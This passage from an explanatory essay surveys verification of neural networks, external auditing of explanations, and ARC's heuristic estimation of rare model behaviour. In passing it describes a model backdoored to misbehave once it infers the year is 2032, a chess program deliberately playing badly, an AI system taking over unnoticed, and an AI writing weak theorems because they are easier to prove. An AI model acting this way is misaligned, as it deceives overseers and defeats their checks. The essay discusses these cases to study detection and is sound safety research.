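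Sälzer and Lange's analysis suggests when to expect this. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, verification takes polynomial time, because a program can try every combination of their states. However large the network is, the program only needs to try the states of the unstable ReLUs, which are those that can change state within the permitted region. Widening the region makes more ReLUs unstable, so the same trained network can be easy to verify near one image and infeasible to verify over a large set of images.

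Worst-case hardness proofs can't show whether trained networks are difficult to interpret, and no theorem guarantees that interpreting them is easy in general. The worst case matters more when someone has a reason to make a network hard to inspect. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, some networks can have behaviour that no efficient inspection can detect.

### Auditing explanations from the outside

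A bank may explain its loan decisions but refuse to publish its model, so applicants and regulators see only the decisions and explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how much data someone in that position would need to check whether the explanations match the model.

In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's framework, an explanation for an input $x$ consists of a region around $x$ and a simple rule meant to match the model there. For example, the rule might be that the bank rejects everyone with an income below £20,000 and less than a year in their job. The local loss is the share of real cases in the region where the rule and the model disagree. The auditor wants to estimate how often the local loss exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. The framework uses this frequency rather than the average loss, which could be low even if a few explanations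 were terrible.

The auditor receives randomly drawn cases with their decisions and explanations, and can test a rule only on other cases that fall in its region. Let $\lambda$, the locality, be the smallest probability that a random case falls in a given explanation's region. Finding one more case in that region takes $1/\lambda$ draws on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an auditing method that needs roughly

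$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, up to logarithmic factors, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the errors the auditor accepts in the threshold and in the final estimate. They also prove that any auditor needs almost as many in terms of $\lambda$, at least for some models and explanations.

High-dimensional data can force $\lambda$ to be tiny. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, with one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. Each explanation is a linear rule that applies inside a ball. If the ball is large, it contains too much of the curved class boundary for a linear rule to fit. For a point on the outer sphere in $d$ dimensions, either the rule is wrong on at least a sixth of the ball's data or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all data. This upper limit is about one case in 20,000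 with 10 dimensions and one in 69 trillion with 30. For regions that small and error tolerances of 0.01, the constants in the proof of the lower bound imply that two billion cases may not be enough.

The framework assumes that the auditor can't choose the cases. An auditor who could submit any input could draw 300 artificial applicants from the region. If none contradicted the rule, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence, whatever the region's size, that the rule fails on at most 1% of such applicants. But artificial applicants may not resemble real ones, and a dishonest provider might recognise them and answer differently. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data. They also warn that a low local loss is only a first requirement, since an explanation can match the model and still mislead.

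Shapley values don't fit this framework because they don't define a region or a rule. An outside auditor of explanations like these would first have to decide what claim to test.

### Which prompts belong to a task?

Hadad and colleagues use a single formula to define the boxes around photographs for an image classifier. No such formula exists for "every prompt that asks who receives the gift". People would disagree about whether some prompts belong in that set, and a verifier can't work with a set whose members nobody can identify.

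One substitute is to list the prompts or generate them from a template. The claim is then precise, but it covers only those prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds circuits on one template and scores them on others, with the best circuits scoring about 1. For three verbal wordings of a task, every circuit scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on all three. In another group, a circuit found on the "4-comma" template scored 0.51 on the "2-comma" template and 0.87 on the "7-comma" one. Whether a circuit found on one template also works on similar templates seems to depend on the task, so it has to be tested on them.

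A second substitute is a ball around a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. Verifiers can handle such a ball, but nearly all the points in it correspond to no text. If the ball is small, the original prompt may be the only real one it contains, in which case the proof doesn't cover even obvious paraphrases.

A classifier that recognises prompts of the task would define a broader set, and the claim would then cover every prompt it accepts. A verifier could in principle analyse the classifier and the model together. The set would be precise, but the classifier will accept some nonsense and reject some prompts that a person would include.

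### From token probabilities to consequences

Guarantees about outputs have a similar problem. Suppose someone proves that, after every possible text, the explanation's next-token probabilities are within a KL divergence of $\delta$ of the model's. KL divergences add up over a sequence, so the total over $T$ tokens is at most $T\delta$. With $\delta=0.001$ and 100 tokens, the limit is 0.1, which still allows an event to have a probability of one in a million under the explanation and more than 1% in the model. After 2,000 tokens the limit is 2, and Pinsker's inequality then shows only that the two probabilities of any event differ by at most 1, which is always true.

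A model that uses tools can easily produce more than 2,000 tokens in one run. It also reads web pages, files and error messages, so the bound has to hold for any text they might contain. A proof restricted to a template would no longer apply once the model read text that didn't fit the template.

Even an exact match in probabilities does not determine the text's effects. The same command may delete a temporary folder on one computer and a company's records on another. Bounding the harm would require a model of the computer, the people who respond and what counts as harm, and no verifier takes these as inputs.

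Narrow properties avoid much of this difficulty. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified take a few measurements and choose among five pieces of advice. One property is that if another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching within a stated range of speeds, the network won't advise that the way is clear. A few inequalities define all the inputs this property covers. For language models, the finite lists of prompts that Somani used specify the inputs just as precisely. A developer can also choose a narrow property of the output, for example that the model never issues a particular command without a permission flag.

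I think this reply works for components with a limited job, but it doesn't apply to much else. The aircraft property covers only one piece of advice, but whether the two aircraft collide also depends on later advice and both pilots' actions. A ban on one command doesn't cover other commands with the same effect. It would often be simpler to have the operating system block the command, which gives the same guarantee without a proof about the network.

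### What the missing part of a dictionary does

Even when the inputs and the tolerance are well defined, a proof must account for whatever the explanation leaves out, which can be a lot for feature dictionaries. A dictionary reconstructs an activation $a$ as $\hat a$, with error $e=a-\hat a$. Adding $e$ back to $\hat a$ restores $a$, so the network behaves exactly as before, even if the dictionary has learned nothing useful.

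*Circuit Tracing* adds the errors back for this reason. For each prompt, it stores them as constants and fixes the attention patterns, so the replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. The match doesn't carry over to other prompts, where the errors are different. If someone edits a feature, the stored errors may no longer be right even for the same prompt.

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, replaced each activation in GPT-2 small with the dictionary's reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions more in every layer, with a KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as large. The error's size therefore understates its effect, because the error tends to lie in directions that affect the later layers more.

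Gurnee compared the dictionary's errors with changes in uniformly random directions, which may be unusually harmless because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later used a more realistic random baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* and no longer found the dictionary's errors unusually damaging. Gurnee's measurement is still valid, but it may reflect how GPT-2 responds to realistic changes in general more than a defect specific to dictionaries.

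For a worst-case bound, either result is a warning against relying on the error's size. For small errors, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\tfrac12\,e^{\top}Fe,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions. If the output responded to only one of them, an error pointing that way would have 768 times the effect of an average random error of the same length. The factor of 2 to 4.5 is an average over text and lies far below this limit. A proof that knows only the length of the error has to assume the most sensitive direction.

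In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. They also found that the tokens that larger dictionaries reconstruct poorly are mostly the same as for smaller ones, so making dictionaries bigger may not remove the hardest errors. Adding the predictable half to the explanation as a linear map would shrink the residual, but the map would be another large matrix to interpret, and the other half of the error would remain.

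The problem remained in 2026. In Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison, both the transcoders and the weight decomposition lost some of the model's predictive performance, and neither has an upper bound on the effect of the omitted part. Unlike the transcoders, the decomposition needs no stored errors, because its pieces and the remainder $\Delta$ add up to the real weights on every input.

### Proofs written by AI systems

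AI systems can now write formal proofs in languages such as Lean, where a program checks every step. Readers don't have to trust the author of such a proof, so errors in AI-written mathematics are less of a concern. AI coding assistants can also help build verifiers, as with Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. In that case the verifier, not the assistant, produces the proofs.

Making proof search easier helps when a short proof exists but nobody has found it. Finding it can take an idea like Gross and colleagues' mean-plus-difference trick, or noticing that a network corrects its own errors. An AI system could look for thousands of such ideas and discard the ones that fail, since a failed proof attempt wastes only the time and compute spent on it.

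A better search can't shorten the shortest proof of a claim. If NP and coNP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, then in any formal system there are true claims that a network never fails whose shortest proofs grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size. An AI system would still have to write out the whole proof, and a program would have to check it. It is unknown whether claims about trained language models are among these. Gross and colleagues suspect that small errors often cancel for no short reason. If they are right, many useful claims have no compact proof. Changing the network could help more than searching harder, as certified training does for image classifiers.

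Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the theorem as stated. If the theorem covers the wrong prompts or leaves out the harmful outcome, Lean will still accept a valid proof of it. This is a practical risk when an AI system writes both the theorem and the proof, because weak theorems are easier to prove. Someone has to notice, for instance, when a certified region around an image is so small that it contains no other ordinary image.

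## Estimates that replace proof with explicit assumptions

An estimate can account for small errors cancelling out, even where no compact proof can. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights by assuming that quantities are unrelated until someone shows a connection. ARC accepts that such an estimate may need revising.

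### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a default that applies when nobody knows how two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are related:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]\approx\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

Mathematicians already use such estimates for questions they can't settle. A random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about $1/\ln^2 N$, which gives about $N/\ln^2 N$ such pairs. That number grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many pairs, although nobody has proved it.

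The same argument predicts just as many prime pairs $x$ and $x+1$, although 2 and 3 are the only such pair because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The argument gave a probability of 1 to a false conclusion because its probabilities allow for chance but not for a connection that nobody has noticed. For $x$ and $x+2$, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%.

A proof checker accepts a proof, accepts a disproof, or returns no verdict. Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have, including that its estimate for a sum must equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and that its estimates must be consistent with proofs. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

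One simple way to estimate a quantity is to take the midpoint between its best proved upper and lower bounds. If $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them, this method gives 1/2 for each of $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. These estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

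### Two ReLUs and a missed correlation

The two units from the verification example show how such an estimate works in a network. Let the input $x$ follow a standard normal distribution, and let

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad v=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.1),\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(v-u).$$

The difference $v-u$ is 0.1 when $x$ is positive, 0 when $x$ is below −0.1, and between 0 and 0.1 otherwise. The true mean of $y$ is 0.052.

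Mean propagation passes only averages from layer to layer. The mean of $x$ is 0, so the method assigns 0 to $u$, 0.1 to $v$ and 0.1 to $y$.

A more detailed version also tracks variances. The means of $u$ and $v$ are 0.399 and 0.451, and their variances are 0.3408 and 0.3816. If the two units were independent, the variance of $v-u$ would be the sum of theirs, about 0.72. For a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean after a ReLU is

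$$\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)+\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution. With $\mu=0.052$ and $\sigma=0.85$ this gives 0.366, seven times the true value.

Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of units varies together. The covariance of $u$ and $v$ is 0.3600, so the variance of their difference is only $0.3408+0.3816-2\times0.3600=0.0024$, and the estimate for $y$ falls to 0.056. This estimate is still slightly too high because the method treats $v-u$ as normally distributed. A normal variable with this mean and variance would be negative about 15% of the time, but $v-u$ is never negative.

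| What the estimate tracks | Estimated mean of $y$ |
|---|---|
| Means | 0.100 |
| Means and variances, with independent units | 0.366 |
| Means, variances and covariances | 0.056 |
| True value | 0.052 |

Adding correct variances made the estimate worse because it still left out the covariance that offsets them. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator. A valid argument can push an estimate in the wrong direction by chance, and someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some.

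### Three conditions at one in a million

Independence is most useful for rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model whose output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold at once. If each has a probability of one in a million, all three hold with probability

$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}.$$

Sampling whole outputs would take about $10^{18}$ runs, on average, to produce one catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs. That is a bare minimum, since a million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition. Using 100 million runs for each condition would give each probability to within about 10%, and the total of 300 million runs would still be far less than $10^{18}$.

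This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If one hidden cause produces all three together, the true probability is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times the estimate. Testing each condition separately would give the same results whether the conditions are independent or share a cause.

An event this rare still matters if a change in the inputs could make it common. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. A tester could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might detect a wrong detail, such as an implausible president. With a good estimator, the tester could instead randomise the details so that a tiny fraction of the newspapers would be convincing. The estimator might then find three neurons that each check one detail and together trigger the bad behaviour, even if no one has produced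 a newspaper that passes all three checks.

### Rare outputs in small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested early versions of this idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight simple types of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and chose each token independently. The rare event was that the model's top prediction was a particular token. They selected tokens for which this happened with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and gave each method as much computation as 65,536 model runs. They estimated the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion prompts. The rarest targets would have appeared only about four times in that sample, so the estimates for them are rough.

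Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution that makes the target token more likely. They corrected for this by weighting each success in proportion to the prompt's probability under the original distribution. One adjusted the token probabilities at each position separately, while the other took a gradient-guided random walk through whole prompts. Both can fail if the search never finds a prompt that produces the target.

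Quadratic logit decomposition relied on the presumption of independence instead. It ran the model on random prompts, split each final activation into two parts that were uncorrelated across the prompts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and a sorting trick made it possible to count the successes without checking each synthetic activation. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, in which case the synthetic activations are unrealistic. The fourth and simplest method fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

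Importance sampling, which searches for examples, did best overall, but quadratic logit decomposition, which assumes independence, also beat ordinary sampling. The comparison was a weak test of using a network's structure, because quadratic logit decomposition uses only the last hidden layer. Hilton said the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

The ranking also depends on the scoring. With $p$ for the true probability and $q$ for the estimate, Wu and Hilton used the loss

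$$\frac pq-\ln\frac pq-1.$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

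Parulekar and Liu also replaced the independence assumption with a search in stages. Nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, can reach an event with probability $10^{-9}$. At each stage, their method keeps the activations closest to producing the target and makes varied copies of them for the next stage. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. The staged method still relies on an assumption, because it draws activations from a fitted distribution that may be wrong about rare cases.

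### The matching sampling principle

By 2025, ARC had adopted a general standard for such methods, which it calls the matching sampling principle. A network with weights $\theta$ produces an output $M_\theta(c,x)$ from a context $c$ and a random input $x$. The task is to estimate the average output over $x$ for a given $c$. Averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output.

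The principle is a conjecture that for every architecture there is an estimator $G$ that does at least as well. For any weights $\theta$, there should be an explanation $\pi$, at most proportional in length to $\theta$, with which $G$ takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network and achieves

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

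With a single context, $\pi$ could simply contain the answer. Averaging over a huge number of contexts prevents this, because a short explanation can't contain all the answers.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator has to deduce its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose the available explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, because nothing in the explanation implies that the other inputs behave like those 100. This requirement is a large part of what the conjecture claims, because ordinary sampling already meets the conditions on time and error.

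ARC aims only to match sampling because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose a network's output depends on just 10 of its 100 input bits, in no particular pattern. The explanation can identify those 10 bits, but the estimator must still check all 1,024 combinations of their values. If it has time for only 512 of them, it does only slightly better than it would by sampling 512 random inputs. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would beat sampling by a wide margin on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

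The principle doesn't include a method for finding the explanation. In a more practical version, a second program monitors training and builds up the explanation in about the same time as training takes, which would roughly double the total computation.

### Random networks without a single run

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that outperforms sampling in one setting. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, alternates weight matrices with a simple function such as a ReLU. The task is to estimate the mean output of a particular network from its weights, when those weights are random and the inputs are normally distributed.

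The method generalises covariance propagation by tracking cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with means and covariances. Higher cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. Without running the network on any input, the algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input distribution, computes the cumulants up to some order $K$ at each layer, and returns the final mean.

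If third-order and higher cumulants are ignored, a series gives the covariance of two units after an activation function $\phi$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)]=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{1}{k!}\,a_k^{(i)}a_k^{(j)}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k .$$

For a ReLU, $a_1$ is the probability that the unit is on, and $a_2$ is the density of its input at zero. In the earlier example, where the inputs to $u$ and $v$ have a covariance of 1, the first term gives 0.270, the second raises the total to 0.349, and the full series gives 0.360. In a random network of width $n$, different units have covariances of about $1/\sqrt n$, so the later terms shrink quickly. A unit's covariance with itself does not shrink, so Wu and colleagues handle terms with repeated units separately. Without this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

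At any fixed depth, the fastest version provably reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$. This is about $n$ times faster than sampling, which takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions and requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be at most of order $1/n^2$. It averages the error over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any individual network.

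The experiments used ReLUs, with widths up to 256. At that width, and for the same amount of computation, the best versions reduced the squared error relative to sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once the algorithm tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often did worse than sampling when compared by running time, and attributes this to unoptimised code.

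The advantage was greater for rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a value in the last hidden layer exceeded 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about $1.8\times10^{-4}$. Their algorithm had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than this threshold, and it beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than the threshold.

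Nobody yet knows whether such methods can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. ARC has opened a public contest on this question with the platform AIcrowd. The main round, which began in June 2026, raised the depth from 8 to 32 layers at a width of 256 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026).

### What training changes

In a wide random network, departures from a normal distribution are small, and the lowest-order ones matter most. Training can make particular higher-order departures important, in which case an algorithm that drops them misses what the network has learned. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

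ARC has also worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first set of weights stays random and training adjusts only the second. Tracking the hidden layer's low-order cumulants isn't enough, because the trained weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest. In ARC's plan, the explanation supplies tables of coefficients that describe the function the network computes, and the estimator combines them in an infinite sum. In 2025, ARC reported that it could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input. It had made substantial progress on more realistic widths but had not fully solved the problem. A complete solution would still not cover networks in which training changes both layers.

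Paul Christiano, executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that the group can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. ARC's *AlgZoo* offers test models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, and he says that explaining them would be a huge milestone.

### When new information arrives

If a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold together, and each is known to have a probability of $10^{-6}$, a proof can establish that the catastrophe has a probability of at most $10^{-6}$, because the combination can't be more common than any one condition. Three million runs without a catastrophe give the same bound at 95% confidence. A heuristic estimate that treats the conditions as independent gives $10^{-18}$.

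If someone later discovers that the conditions share a cause, the estimate may rise a trillionfold. The proved bound would still hold, and so would the statistical one, with its stated confidence and for the distribution that was sampled. But the estimate provides a best guess where a proof would be too long or too loose and sampling would find nothing. It suits decisions such as which of two models to investigate first. Showing that a failure rate stays below a legal limit would require a proof or enough samples.

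A mistake in the explanation can only weaken the bound in an accuracy proof with a pessimal ablation. ARC's estimator relies on its explanation being correct, so a false claim in it can make the estimate wrong in either direction. ARC considers this acceptable when a program builds the explanation during training, because the error would still be small on average over training runs. ARC doesn't expect it to be feasible to check the explanation independently, because this could multiply the running time by the number of weights.

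An average over training runs is less reassuring if developers train a network to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, as ARC hopes they will. Training could lower the estimate by making catastrophes rarer, or by producing correlations that the estimator misses. ARC's principle is meant to cover this case because it applies to any weights, regardless of how they were chosen, but it remains a conjecture.

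### Explanations that nobody can read

Critics question whether independence assumptions are the right foundation for understanding trained networks, which may have regularities that call for different ideas. The best results so far come from random networks, where independence is closest to true by design. Christiano replies that trained networks differ from other computational systems only in their complexity, and that people have nearly always found explanations eventually when a simulation or a pattern in the primes surprised them. He thinks explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but that finding them is probably much harder than training the networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

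Another objection is that a complete account of a network's computation doesn't determine which outcomes people should want to avoid. Christiano proposes using the estimator to calculate the chance that something would look badly wrong if people investigated. He concedes that this fails if a system could take over without investigators noticing, and that this case would need further philosophical work. The estimator would also need a formal description of the network's inputs, and for real-world text, that description is as hard to write for an estimate as for a proof.

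ARC allows explanations to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Christiano said that an explanation of a chess program should make it possible to predict the program's win rate using less computation than playing the games. It would not teach a person the rules of chess. If the program deliberately played badly in some positions, the explanation would not contain the statement "it isn't trying", but the estimated chance of winning would be lower in those positions.

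This compresses the network's behaviour, since a full table of outputs for 100 input bits would have about $10^{30}$ rows, but it doesn't give people an understanding of the network, so it is not an explanation by the standard that requires both. ARC describes its aim as algorithmic understanding, in contrast to the partial human understanding that most interpretability research seeks. Algorithmic understanding may be enough to estimate the probability of a precisely defined failure.

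Assumptions are harder to check in a very large explanation. If a short argument wrongly treats the primality of neighbouring numbers as independent, a reader can easily correct it by remembering that every second number is even. In an explanation with billions of entries, every independence assumption could be explicit and still go unread, so another program would have to find any missed correlations.
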